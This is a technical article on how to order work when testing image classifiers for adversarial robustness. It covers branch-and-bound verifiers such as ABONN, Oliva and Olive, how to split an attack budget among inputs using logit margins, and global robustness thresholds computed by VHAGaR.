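For a single input, it therefore makes sense to start with the hardest rival, which is probably the one with the lowest certified margin bound. That rival is also a good first place to look for a counterexample, so the tester doesn't need to decide in advance whether to expect a proof or a counterexample. For a queue of inputs, where each proof counts separately, it makes sense to start with the easiest cases instead.

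A tester who gives up after one timeout might miss a counterexample for a later rival. A tester with several machines can reduce that risk by checking the rivals in parallel and stopping all the runs as soon as one finds a counterexample.

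## Ordering subproblems inside a verifier

Even for one input and one rival class, a complete verifier may have to divide the region around the input into thousands of subproblems and choose which to work on next. It can rank them by a certified margin bound, a proven lower bound on the gap between the original class and its rivals over a whole region. The logit margin can't rank regions because it describes only a single point.

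### Branch and bound

α,β-CROWN and many other complete verifiers use a method called branch and bound. For local robustness, it works like this:

1. Compute a certified margin bound p for the region.
2. If p is positive, the region contains no counterexample, so the verifier is finished with it.
3. If p is negative, take the point where the bounding method's approximation is lowest and run the network on it. If the network gives this point a different class, it is a counterexample and the search ends.
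4. If the point keeps its original class, choose a ReLU unit whose input can be either positive or negative in this region. Split the region into two subproblems, one for each sign.
5. Repeat the process for each subproblem.

Within each subproblem, the chosen ReLU is linear, so the bounding method no longer has to approximate it. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) explains that a subproblem's bound is therefore at least as tight as its parent's. Splitting always ends, because the network is linear once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, but a network with K ReLU units has up to 2^K combinations of signs.

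α,β-CROWN can also split the range of an input value instead of a ReLU. This suits networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of input values.

The subproblems form a tree. Suppose a verifier starts with region R and would get these results:

| Subproblem | Parent | Bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | none | −3.0 | Split into A and B |
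| A | R | −2.4 | Split into A1 and A2 |
| B | R | −2.8 | Split into B1 and B2 |
| A1 | A | 0.2 | Proved |
| A2 | A | −0.7 | Needs splitting |
| B1 | B | 0.3 | Proved |
| B2 | B | −2.1 | Counterexample found |

A breadth-first search finishes each level of the tree before starting the next, so it computes all seven bounds before it finds the counterexample. A search that always splits the subproblem with the lowest bound goes from R to B and computes only five bounds, those for R, A, B, B1 and B2.

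Now suppose that the network is robust. The candidate at B2 is spurious, and splitting A2 and B2 gives four more subproblems, all with positive bounds. The verifier then computes the same eleven bounds whatever order it visits the subproblems in. This is because, as *Fast and Complete* (2020) explains, the bound for the whole region is the lowest of the subproblems' bounds, so the verifier has to raise every one of them above zero. As with rival classes, the order can save time only if a counterexample exists.

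Choosing which ReLU to split is a separate decision. It changes the size of the tree, so it can also speed up proofs. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes well-chosen splits as essential to efficient verification.

### The bound of a region and the margin at a point

Let M be the smallest gap between the original class and any rival within the ball around an input. The input itself is in the ball, so its logit margin m is at least M. The certified margin bound p is at most M. Therefore

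p ≤ M ≤ m.

A counterexample exists if M is negative. We can't infer this from the logit margin, which is the gap at only one point, or from a negative p, because the bound may be too low. We can write p = M − s, where s is the looseness of the approximation. Suppose region A has M = −0.5 and s = 0.5, while region B has M = 1 and s = 4. Their bounds are −1 and −3, so ranking by lowest bound puts B ahead of A, although only A contains a counterexample.

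Much of the looseness comes from how bounding methods approximate ReLUs. If a unit's input lies between −4 and 4, a common method bounds its output from above with a straight line that rises from 0 to 4. At an input of 0, the line is at 2, but the ReLU's output is 0. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) observes that the few places where this error is largest often lower the bound. A very negative bound may therefore come from a few badly approximated units rather than a nearby decision boundary.

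### A score that combines depth and bound

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, introduced ABONN, a verifier that visits subproblems in order of "counterexample potentiality". Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, use the same score in a verifier called Oliva. For a subproblem with a negative bound and a spurious candidate, it is

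score = λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · p/p_min.

The depth is the number of ReLUs the verifier has fixed to reach the subproblem, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, and p_min is the lowest bound in the tree. Since p and p_min are both negative, p/p_min lies between 0 and 1 and is largest for the most negative bounds. A proved subproblem scores −∞, and one with a real counterexample scores +∞.

The bound term gives higher priority to regions where the approximation extends furthest past the decision boundary. The depth term partly corrects for the looseness of that approximation. Deeper subproblems have fewer approximated ReLUs, so a bound that is still negative there is stronger evidence of a counterexample.

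The weight λ, between 0 and 1, decides how much depth counts. Take a network with ten ReLUs and p_min = −4:

| Subproblem | Depth | Bound | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 6 | −1 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| D | 2 | −3 | 0.48 | 0.31 |

At λ = 0.5 the verifier works on D first, and at λ = 0.8 it works on C first. The order changes at λ ≈ 0.56.

Depth has far less influence in a realistic network because K is so large. With 6,244 ReLUs, as in one of the CIFAR-10 networks used to test Oliva, the same two subproblems would change places only at λ ≈ 0.999. At the default λ of 0.5, the score ranks such a network's subproblems almost entirely by bound.

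### How ABONN and Oliva search the tree

ABONN uses Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most of its effort on promising branches but occasionally tries others. Each round starts at the root and moves down the tree, choosing at each split the child with the larger value of

R + c · √(2 ln N_parent / N_child).

R is the highest score in the child's branch, and N_parent and N_child are the numbers of subproblems examined so far in the parent's and child's branches. The search splits each unsplit subproblem it reaches, computes bounds for both halves and updates the scores above them.

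The constant c, 0.2 by default, controls how much the search favours less explored branches. Suppose the parent's branch contains 21 subproblems. One child has 17 of them and an R of 0.70, and the other has 3 and an R of 0.60. Their values are 0.82 and 0.88, so ABONN chooses the second child despite its lower R. With c = 0, it would always choose the child with the higher R.

Oliva has two variants. The greedy variant always moves to the higher-scoring child. The other variant is based on simulated annealing, a search method that makes many random choices at first and fewer later. At each split, it chooses between the two children at random with probability exp(−d/T), where d is the difference between their scores, and otherwise takes the higher-scoring child. The temperature T starts at 1 and falls by 1 per cent per round. If the scores differ by 0.2, the chance of taking the lower-scoring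 child is about 41 per cent at the start, 29 per cent after 100 rounds and under 1 per cent after 300.

### Results on fragile and robust inputs

Fukuda and colleagues tested ABONN on 552 local robustness problems from two MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. ABONN solved 397, compared with 230 for a breadth-first search with the same bounding method and rule for choosing ReLUs. All of the improvement came from CIFAR-10. On MNIST, ABONN solved 149 problems and breadth-first search 154.

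Zhang and colleagues tested Oliva on 690 problems of the same kind:

| Network | Problems | Breadth-first | α,β-CROWN | Oliva, greedy | Oliva, annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 100 | 96 | 87 | 95 | 99 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 78 | 65 | 44 | 67 | 53 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 173 | 42 | 58 | 154 | 159 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 143 | 33 | 55 | 92 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 196 | 40 | 63 | 131 | 112 |

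The comparison with breadth-first search is fairer than the one with α,β-CROWN, which provides little evidence about visiting order because the tools also differ in their bounding methods and in how they choose ReLUs. Both studies also ran on an eight-core processor, whereas α,β-CROWN is built for graphics processors.

The greedy variant of Oliva had a median speedup of 2.21-fold, far below Oliva's headline figure of 80-fold. Its medians were 1.04 and 1.10 on the MNIST networks and between 2.80 and 6.93 on the CIFAR-10 networks. At worst, it took about 50 times as long as breadth-first search. That can happen when a misleading score leads the search deep into one branch while a counterexample lies near the top of another.

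The gains came mainly from problems with counterexamples, where the median speedup was about 2.5 on the base CIFAR-10 network and about 3 on the deep one. On problems that ended in a proof, Oliva was about as fast as breadth-first search. These figures appear to cover only problems that both methods solved, which would explain why the base network's median here is lower than its overall median of 6.93.

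ABONN showed the same pattern on the two-layer MNIST network, but on the deep CIFAR-10 network it also completed proofs faster. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that the visiting order led to better choices of which ReLU to split. But in their published algorithm, that choice depends only on the subproblem, so the order can't change the tree. Either the program uses information that the published algorithm leaves out, or something other than the order saved the time.

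Zhang and colleagues also compared Oliva's annealing variant with ABONN on 34 problems with counterexamples. On the harder ones, repeated annealing runs often succeeded where ABONN ran out of time. Different random seeds send the search down different branches, but several runs also take more total time than one.

These savings would probably be smaller in a tool that runs PGD first. ABONN and Oliva start by computing a bound, so PGD might have found some of their counterexamples in seconds. Once an attack has run, the order of subproblems matters only for the fragile inputs it missed.

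### Reusing the order after a small change to the network

Developers often alter a network slightly after verifying it, for example by setting some weights to zero (pruning) or storing them with fewer bits (quantisation). *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Olive, which verifies the altered network using the tree of subproblems from the original verification. An earlier tool, Ivan, also reuses this tree, skipping the subproblems that the verifier had to split last time and starting with those at the ends of the branches.

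Olive starts with the same subproblems but orders them. Its greedy variant takes the deepest first and uses the old bounds only to break ties. Its balanced variant introduces them gradually in that order and divides its effort between them using ABONN's selection rule and score.

Across 1,445 problems on 15 altered networks, greedy and balanced Olive both had a higher average speedup than Ivan on 14 of the networks. But Ivan solved 105 of the problems that ordinary branch and bound had failed to solve within the time limit, compared with 78 for greedy Olive and 85 for balanced Olive. Olive was again faster than Ivan on fragile inputs and about as fast at proofs.

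Reusing the tree works only if the networks are similar enough. On two CIFAR-10 networks, Olive was two to three times as fast as ordinary branch and bound when up to 3 per cent of the weights were pruned. At 7 per cent it was about 8 to 14 times slower, and at 12 per cent it was more than 30 times slower. Ivan slowed down by the same amounts, so the cause was the outdated tree, not the order in which Olive used it.

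### Separating the bound from the depth

Testing whether the bound itself helps requires comparing searches with and without it. Zhang and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 1 for greedy Oliva on 25 problems from the wide CIFAR-10 network. The average speedup over breadth-first search ranged from 3.39 to 4.69 and was highest at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1 the score ignores the bound, yet the search was still at least 3.39 times as fast as breadth-first search, so most of the speedup didn't depend on the bound.

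Breadth-first search is easy to beat when counterexamples lie deep in the tree. If the verifier can't prove any subproblem in the first ten levels, breadth-first search computes 1,023 bounds before it reaches depth 10, while a search that goes straight down one branch computes only 21. If many branches contain counterexamples, even a poorly informed choice of branch will often lead to one.

The results for λ = 0.5 are also hard to interpret, because depth has so little weight at that setting that the order should be almost the same as at λ = 0. With only 25 problems, a few unusual ones could account for the difference. Fukuda and colleagues also found λ = 0.5 best for ABONN and concluded that both depth and bound are closely related to the presence of a counterexample.

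The Olive study compares the bound and depth more directly, on 375 problems. Its balanced variant was on average 7.67 times as fast as Ivan in the version labeled "bound" and 5.33 times as fast in the version labeled "depth". Each version was meant to score subproblems by that measure alone, but the published settings contradict the labels. The settings table gives depth a weight of 0 in the "depth" version and 1 in the "bound" version, the reverse of what the scoring formula requires. The results suggest that the bound is more useful if the labels are correct, but depth did better if the table is correct. Both versions also introduced the old subproblems in order of depth, so neither entirely removed the influence of depth.

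Ranking subproblems by bound predates all of these tools. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) suggested using earlier bounds to choose the next region, which is essentially what greedy Oliva does at λ = 0. The standard algorithm in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) still keeps its subproblems in a plain queue.

To measure how much the bound contributes, a tester can collect fragile inputs that PGD failed to break and run the same verifier on them with λ = 0 and again with λ = 1. Recording both the time and the number of bounds computed before each counterexample is found would separate the effect of the order from differences between programs.

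## Dividing an attack budget among inputs

A tester who measures robust accuracy with an attack often has a fixed budget to divide among the inputs. For a gradient attack such as PGD, the budget is counted in steps, each of which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. If the tester can see only the network's outputs, the budget is counted in queries, each of which is one run of the network on a chosen input. It is easier to divide a budget among attacks than among proofs, because a tester can pause an attack after any step and see how far the logit margin has fallen.

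### The margin as an attack's loss

Many attacks already use the margin as the quantity to push below zero. PGD traditionally increases the cross-entropy loss, −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability of the true class y. This loss has no fixed value at the decision boundary. In a ten-class network, a tie between the true class and a rival can occur at any loss from 0.69 to 2.30, depending on the other eight classes. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss avoids this by using the logits directly:

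CW = (largest logit among the other classes) − f_y.

This is the true-class margin with its sign reversed, so it becomes positive once another class is ahead.

The CW loss grows with the scale of the logits, so Croce and Hein designed a scale-free version for AutoAttack, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = CW / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

For an image of a cat with logits of 5.0 for cat, 3.0 for dog and 1.0 for frog, CW is −2.0 and DLR is −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes CW to −200 but leaves DLR at −0.5.

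Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 networks, using their adaptive-step version of PGD. Average robust accuracy was 54.00 per cent with cross-entropy, 49.46 with CW and 48.53 with DLR, where a lower figure means a stronger attack. On individual networks, CW was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. On one CIFAR-10 network whose large logits made the cross-entropy gradient vanish, accuracy was 79.67 per cent under the cross-entropy attack and 41.16 under a targeted DLR attack.

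DLR is less suitable for ranking inputs, because its denominator, the top logit's lead over the third, differs from one input to the next and does not measure how fast the gap to the second can close. A second image with logits of 5.0, 4.0 and 3.9 has a margin of 1.0 and a DLR of −0.91. Ranking by margin puts this image closer to misclassification than the cat image, and ranking by DLR reverses the order.

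Researchers still disagree about which form of the margin guides an attack best. Gao and colleagues found the plain logit margin more reliable than the CW attack. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, use the gap between probabilities instead and report better results than earlier individual attacks. All these margins are zero at a tie, so they give the same test for whether an attack has succeeded, but they lead the attack along different paths and rank the unbroken inputs differently.

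An attack that uses the CW loss already computes the margin at every step, so ranking inputs by margin takes no extra work. Before the first step, the ranking uses the clean margin of each correctly classified input, which is the logit margin of the unaltered input, and after some steps it uses the margin that remains.

### Ranking again at every restart

In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) use the remaining margin to decide which images to stop attacking. They first tested whether the margin could identify the images worth continuing to attack. They attacked five adversarially trained networks with up to 2,000 steps per image and labelled an image attackable if the attack succeeded. They then repeated the attack and recorded where the attackable images ranked by margin loss.

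After 100 steps, attackable images ranked only within the top 60 per cent. With more steps they moved into the top 5 per cent and eventually the top 0.1 per cent. About a third of the correctly classified images on these networks are attackable, so they can't all fit into the top 5 per cent. The figures make sense if they describe only attackable images that the attack had not yet broken.

On that reading, the loose early ranking doesn't contradict the strong results for the clean margin on robustly trained networks. By step 100 the attack has broken most of the fragile images, including nearly all the easy ones. It must then find a few slow-breaking images among thousands of robust ones, which is much harder than separating fragile images from robust ones at the start. The clean margin is unlikely to do this well, since the same loss ranks these images poorly even after 100 steps. The remaining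 margin becomes a better guide as the attack proceeds because it equals the clean margin minus the amount the attack has removed, so it also reflects how fast each gap has been closing.

Adaptive Auto Attack therefore discards images gradually. It attacks each image in several runs from different starting points. Before each new run it sorts the images by margin loss, drops those with the largest remaining margins, and gives the others more steps:

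| Run | Share of images dropped | Steps for each remaining image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 25 |
| 2 | 10% | 30 |
| 6 | 50% | 50 |
| 10 | 90% | 50 |

If the attack found no counterexamples along the way, images kept for all ten runs would get 425 steps each, and those dropped after the first run would get 25. An equal split of the same total would give every image 210 steps. These figures exclude the few steps the method uses to choose each starting point.

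The method also records which directions of change in the logits led to counterexamples in the first run, and uses them to choose better starting points. Liu and colleagues tested the two parts separately, with 500 steps per image. The table shows robust accuracy, in per cent, for PGD on four CIFAR-10 networks named after their training methods.

| Network | PGD | With adaptive starting points | With discarding as well |
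|---|---|---|---|
| RLPE | 60.65 | 59.61 | 59.51 |
| Self-adaptive | 54.29 | 53.37 | 53.23 |
| OAAT | 51.50 | 51.08 | 51.04 |
| Feature Scatter | 52.98 | 38.08 | 36.72 |

With discarding, the attack succeeded on 4 to 14 more of the 10,000 test images on the first three networks, and on 136 more on Feature Scatter. Across all four attacks that Liu and colleagues modified, discarding lowered robust accuracy by 0.04 to 0.40 percentage points on the first three networks and by 1.17 to 1.67 on Feature Scatter. Their analysis suggests that Feature Scatter masks its gradients, which would explain why longer attacks on fewer images help more on that network.

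Even these small gains may not come from the ranking alone. Liu and colleagues didn't try dropping the same number of images at random, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of choosing the right images from the benefit of longer runs. On all 47 CIFAR networks they tested, the complete method gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, by 0.1 percentage points on average, and used about a tenth of the forward passes. Most of that reduction in passes probably comes from replacing AutoAttack's four attacks with one.

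### Choosing images when each query is expensive

An attacker who needs only a few counterexamples can gain much more from attacking inputs in a good order. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) study an attacker who can query a target network but can't see inside it, and who has similar networks of their own. The attacker starts with a pool of correctly classified images, called seeds, and wants to find as many counterexamples as possible with a limited number of queries.

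In the first phase, the attacker runs PGD against the local networks and submits each resulting image to the target once to see whether it also fools the target. Suya and colleagues ranked the seeds by how many local networks their adversarial images fooled, from most to fewest, and broke ties in favor of seeds that had needed fewer PGD steps.

They tested this on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, using 1,000 seeds and three ordinary local networks. Finding counterexamples for 1 per cent of the seeds took an average of 20.4 queries in ranked order and 100.8 in random order. For 5 per cent, the averages were 218.2 and 496.6. With two adversarially trained local networks, more of the images transferred, so random order needed only 26.0 queries for the first 1 per cent. Ranking the seeds reduced this to 11.8.

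Suya and colleagues also tried ordering seeds by the gap between the local networks' top two confidence scores. They found no significant difference from ordering by step count, but they don't publish the figures. The step count takes no extra work because the attacker has to run the local attack anyway. The result suggests that a tester who hasn't run a local attack might do about as well using the gap, which needs only a forward pass.

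The second phase attacks the remaining seeds with AutoZOOM, which estimates gradients from queries and may use up to 4,000 per seed. Suya and colleagues rank these seeds by the target network's loss, which is the log-probability of the true class minus that of the most probable other class. This equals the logit margin as long as the network still classifies the image correctly. They compute the loss at the adversarial image from the local networks, where AutoZOOM also starts, using the probabilities the target returned for the failed query in the first phase.

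The table gives the average number of queries needed for additional counterexamples in the second phase, using the ordinary local networks.

| Additional counterexamples | Ranked by target's loss | Ranked by local steps | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,248 | 3,465 | 26,336 |
| 100 | 6,229 | 51,962 | 301,635 |

The margin at an already perturbed image was therefore a much better guide than the local step count, partly because the margin comes from the target itself.

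Suya and colleagues also ranked seeds by the target's loss on the unaltered images, for an attack that didn't use local networks. On the robust CIFAR-10 network, the first 10 counterexamples took 1,070 queries, compared with 25,005 in random order. A perfect order, which requires knowing in advance how many queries each seed needs, would have taken 34. Computing the loss for 1,000 seeds takes 1,000 queries, which probably accounts for nearly all of the 1,070. If so, ranking by the clean margin came close to the perfect order. An attacker who needs only ten counterexamples could save queries by scoring only a random part of the pool.

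The clean loss was less reliable on an ordinary ImageNet network. With 100 seeds, finding the first counterexample took 32,490 queries on average when the seeds were ranked by loss, compared with 22,178 in random order. The ranking helped later, when finding five counterexamples took 89,541 queries instead of 199,595. Suya and colleagues suggest that the loss is a poor guide there because ImageNet networks overfit natural images. Another possible reason is that the attack aimed for each image's least likely class, so the score measured the gap to that class and not to the runner-up. The result is therefore weak evidence about the logit margin.

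### Sharing 50 steps among five inputs

A small example shows when it helps to run a few steps before ranking. Suppose five inputs have these margins, and each attack step lowers the margin by a fixed amount until it crosses zero or levels off:

| Input | Clean margin | Fall per step | Steps needed to break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.10 | 4 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.01 | Robust |
| C | 0.9 | 0.01 | Robust |
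| D | 1.3 | 0.10 | 13 |
| E | 1.5 | 0.10 | 15 |

The tester has 50 steps and stops attacking an input as soon as it breaks.

**Equal shares.** Each input gets 10 steps, and only A breaks. Sharing A's six unused steps evenly among the others still leaves D short.

**Smallest clean margin first.** With a limit of 20 steps per input, the attack breaks A in 4 steps, then spends 20 each on B and C without breaking either. Only 6 steps remain for D, which is not enough, so the attack finds one counterexample. With a limit of 13 steps per input, it would also have broken D.

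The attack can also give every input a few steps, then rank the unbroken inputs again by their new margins. Each input gets up to 8 steps. A breaks after 4, so this stage uses 36 of the 50 steps. The margins are now 0.50 for D, 0.62 for B, 0.70 for E and 0.82 for C. The remaining 14 steps go to the inputs with the smallest margins first. D breaks after 5 more steps, and B gets the other 9 but doesn't break. The attack finds counterexamples for two inputs, A and D.

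The tester can do better by dividing each remaining margin by its average fall per step. This predicts that D needs 5 more steps, E needs 7, B needs 62 and C needs 82. Attacking D and then E uses 12 of the last 14 steps and brings the total to three counterexamples. The calculation resembles the gradient-normalised margin, but it uses the slope along the path the attack took.

As with distances, the clean margin ranks the inputs wrongly here only because the slopes differ. Margins fall less regularly in real attacks than in this example, so the predicted number of steps may be far off for an input whose margin falls slowly at first and quickly later.

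### Stopping rules and other recent methods

Recent work saves most of its steps by stopping attacks that can no longer succeed. PGD with a fixed step size and no momentum chooses its next point entirely from its current one, so if it returns to a point it has already visited, it will repeat the same cycle for ever. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, stop the attack when a point repeats. This gives exactly the same robust accuracy as running every step, whereas discarding images by margin may drop one on which the attack would later have succeeded.

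Doldo and colleagues tested 12 robustly trained networks with a limit of 1,000 steps per image. Cycle detection removed between 42 and 96 per cent of the steps on ten of them, but less than 2 per cent on two CIFAR-100 networks, where attacks rarely repeated a point before reaching the limit. A cycle doesn't rule out a counterexample, but when they used the saved steps to try new starting points for the CIFAR networks, robust accuracy fell by at most 0.34 percentage points.

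The attacks also took few steps on the images they broke, with a median of two or three on every network. On one CIFAR-10 network, PGD without cycle detection took 5,968,606 steps, even though it stopped whenever it found a counterexample. Only about 7,600 of those steps, or 0.13 per cent, went on images that broke. As with a verifier, sorting by clean margin therefore saves almost nothing if every image gets its full allowance.

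Some evaluations use shorter attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reduces the number of steps from 100 to 40, because attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed early, and notes that some borderline images will survive the shorter attack. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) aims to reduce computation within the attack instead of choosing among inputs.

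The budget can also be divided among attacks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) start with a pool of minimum-perturbation attacks and repeatedly add queries where they expect the largest improvement per query, counting each forward or backward pass as one query. They measure improvement by how closely the combined attacks match the smallest perturbations found by the whole pool. They chose the allocations on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image.

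4,000 queries were enough to match or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 test networks under the ℓ2 norm, and 12,000 were enough on 10 of them under ℓ∞. The comparison covers a range of perturbation limits, while AutoAttack is designed to test one limit at a time. Every image gets the same number of queries, so this method could be combined with a ranking of inputs. It also returns a distance for each image, which a tester can use to check how well the logit margin ranks the images.

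The closest recent work to a margin-based budget concerns object detectors, not classifiers. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, attack a detector so that it misses a person in a street scene. For each person, they define a margin g as the logarithm of the detector's confidence minus the logarithm of its detection threshold. They then estimate the distance at which g reaches zero:

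distance ≈ 2g / (b + √(b² − 2κg)).

Here b is the norm of the gradient of g, and κ is the curvature of g in the direction of steepest descent. With no curvature, the estimate is the gradient-normalised margin, g/b. If g is 1 and b is 2, the estimate is 0.50 for κ = 0 and 0.67 for κ = 1.5, because positive curvature makes g fall more slowly as the attack proceeds. If 2κg exceeds b², the approximation never reaches zero, so the formula has no real solution.

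An image's score is the smallest distance calculated for any person in it. On BDD100K, a set of driving scenes, the score's rank correlation with the number of PGD steps needed was 0.975. For TOG, an attack designed for detectors, the correlation was 0.607. Xu, Wang and Lu don't report the correlation for g alone, so it is unclear how much the gradient and curvature add.

They use the score in the opposite way to Liu and colleagues, giving more steps to images that look harder. They also assign the same set of budgets to images at random, a comparison missing from the earlier study. The table shows the percentage-point gain in the share of images successfully attacked.

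| Images | Attack | Gain over random assignment | Gain over equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | PGD | 5.78 | 3.45 |
| BDD100K | TOG | 5.00 | 2.52 |
| EventPed | PGD | 1.69 | −0.41 |
| EventPed | TOG | 0.07 | 2.67 |

The ranking clearly helped on BDD100K, but results were mixed on EventPed, a harder set of pedestrian images. A high score can mean that an image is fragile but slow to break, in which case extra steps are useful, or that it is robust, in which case they are wasted. A tester can attack a small random sample with a generous step limit, then give high-scoring images more steps if many of those in the sample break late, or drop them early if almost none do.

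## Proving that all inputs above a margin threshold are robust

Ranking inputs by logit margin only determines which ones a tester checks first. If a verifier can prove that every possible input with a margin above some threshold is locally robust, the tester can skip those inputs. The thresholds that Ngnawé and colleagues found for each network don't justify skipping inputs, because they came from a set of test images and missed 5 per cent of the fragile ones.

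A Lipschitz constant L gives a margin threshold of √2 · L · ε, above which every input is robust to ℓ2 changes of size up to ε, but on ordinary networks this threshold is usually too high to be useful. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, formally verified a program that certifies single predictions in networks built for certification. Other methods look for a lower threshold by analysing two runs of the network together.

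### Why a threshold is necessary

No classifier that uses more than one class can be locally robust at every input. Suppose it assigns one input to class A and another to class B, and consider points along the straight line between them, spaced no more than ε apart. The class must change between two consecutive points, and each of those points is a counterexample to robustness at the other. This is true however well the classifier is trained, as long as every point on the line is a valid input.

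A threshold on the margin excludes the inputs closest to the decision boundary. It is valid only if it exceeds the margin of every fragile input, including those in regions where the logits change fastest.

### The minimal globally robust bound

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, define this threshold separately for each class c. They call a network δ-globally robust for c if, for every input x and every allowed change from x to x′,

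f_c(x) − max_{j≠c} f_j(x) ≥ δ implies that x′ also gets class c.

The left-hand side is the logit margin when the network predicts c. The smallest δ that satisfies the condition is the minimal globally robust bound. The VHAGaR verifier computes either this bound or a range that contains it.

A single steep region can raise the bound for the whole class. Suppose a two-class network takes one number between 0 and 1, and predicts class A below 0.4 and above 0.9. The margin of class A falls by 10 per unit towards the boundary at 0.4 and by 100 per unit towards the one at 0.9. With a perturbation limit of ε = 0.05, fragile inputs have margins of up to 0.5 near the first boundary and up to 5 near the second, so the bound for class A is 5. The input 0.1 is robust, because its distance from the nearest boundary is six times ε, but its margin is only 3, so the bound doesn't prove it robust.

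An older property, (ε, δ)-global robustness, requires that the network's outputs differ by at most δ whenever two inputs are within ε of each other. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) is an attempt to verify it. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that this property doesn't show whether the class changes. It does imply a margin threshold of 2δ, because the gap between two logits can shrink by at most 2δ if neither can change by more than δ. That threshold may be far higher than necessary, because the logits may change most where they rise and fall together.

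### Two copies of the network in one problem

VHAGaR searches for the fragile input with the largest margin. It encodes the network twice, once for an input x and once for its altered version x′, and solves this problem for each rival class t:

- maximise δ,
- where class c leads every other class by at least δ at x,
- class t has the highest logit at x′,
- and x′ is an allowed alteration of x. For ℓ∞ changes, no pixel differs by more than ε.

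The minimal globally robust bound is just above the largest δ that has a solution.

This is a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Each ReLU has a switch a. If its input ẑ lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, four constraints fix its output z:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ u · a and z ≤ ẑ − l · (1 − a).

These constraints give z = ẑ when a = 1 and z = 0 when a = 0. Checking local robustness takes one copy of the network, because the original input is known. Here the original input is unknown, so the check needs a second copy, and a network with 100 undecided ReLUs has 200 switches and up to 2²⁰⁰ combinations.

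VHAGaR reduces the work in two ways. First, it looks for relations between the copies. If the allowed change blackens one pixel, units that don't depend on that pixel have the same value in both copies, so their switches must agree. Second, it searches for fragile inputs with large margins, using a version of PGD that changes both the input and its perturbation. The search starts from up to 10,000 inputs with a wide range of margins. The largest margin it finds for a fragile input gives the solver an initial lower bound.

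If time runs out, the solver returns a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound comes from a fragile input the solver found. The upper bound is still a valid threshold, although a smaller one might exist.

### VHAGaR's thresholds and the images above them

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested six networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey-scale images of clothing. They allowed up to three hours for each pair of original and target classes. The table gives their ℓ∞ results, averaged over the pairs. The margins are percentages of the largest margin any input can reach for the class.

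| Network | Neurons | ε | Range containing the threshold | Largest margin of a dataset image | Minutes per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 100 | 0.05 | 57–58% | 73% | 3.9 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 100 | 0.1 | 80–81% | 73% | 0.4 |
| MNIST, smaller convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% | 180 |
| MNIST, smaller convolutional | 550 | 0.1 | 49–59% | 30% | 166 |
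| MNIST, larger convolutional | 2,077 | 0.05 | 25% | 42% | 4.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 30–59% | 46% | 178 |

A threshold is useful for testing only if some real images have margins above it. For the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.05, the proven threshold is a logit margin of about 1.9 and the largest margin of any dataset image is about 2.4, so the proof covers images with margins between these values. At ε = 0.1, the threshold is higher than the margin of any image. The smaller MNIST convolutional network has no images above the proven threshold at either ε, although at 0.05 a longer run might find a threshold low enough to cover some. These figures are averages, so individual classes may differ.

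The averages also overstate coverage, because each threshold rules out only one target class. Ruling out every change of class requires a margin above the highest of the nine thresholds, which can differ greatly. For example, if the smaller MNIST convolutional network classifies an image as a 5 with a margin above 2, blackening a 5-by-5 square near the centre can't change the classification to 4. Ruling out a change to 0 requires a margin above 13.

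At the usual MNIST limit of 0.3, the thresholds would be at least as high. On the convolutional MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, the thresholds for shifts of one to three pixels were already 92 to 99 per cent of the largest possible margin.

VHAGaR improved greatly on Marabou, which Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen extended to search for the same threshold. In every test they list for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, Marabou's upper bound on the threshold exceeded 100 per cent, so it proved nothing about any input.

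### Thresholds on softmax confidence

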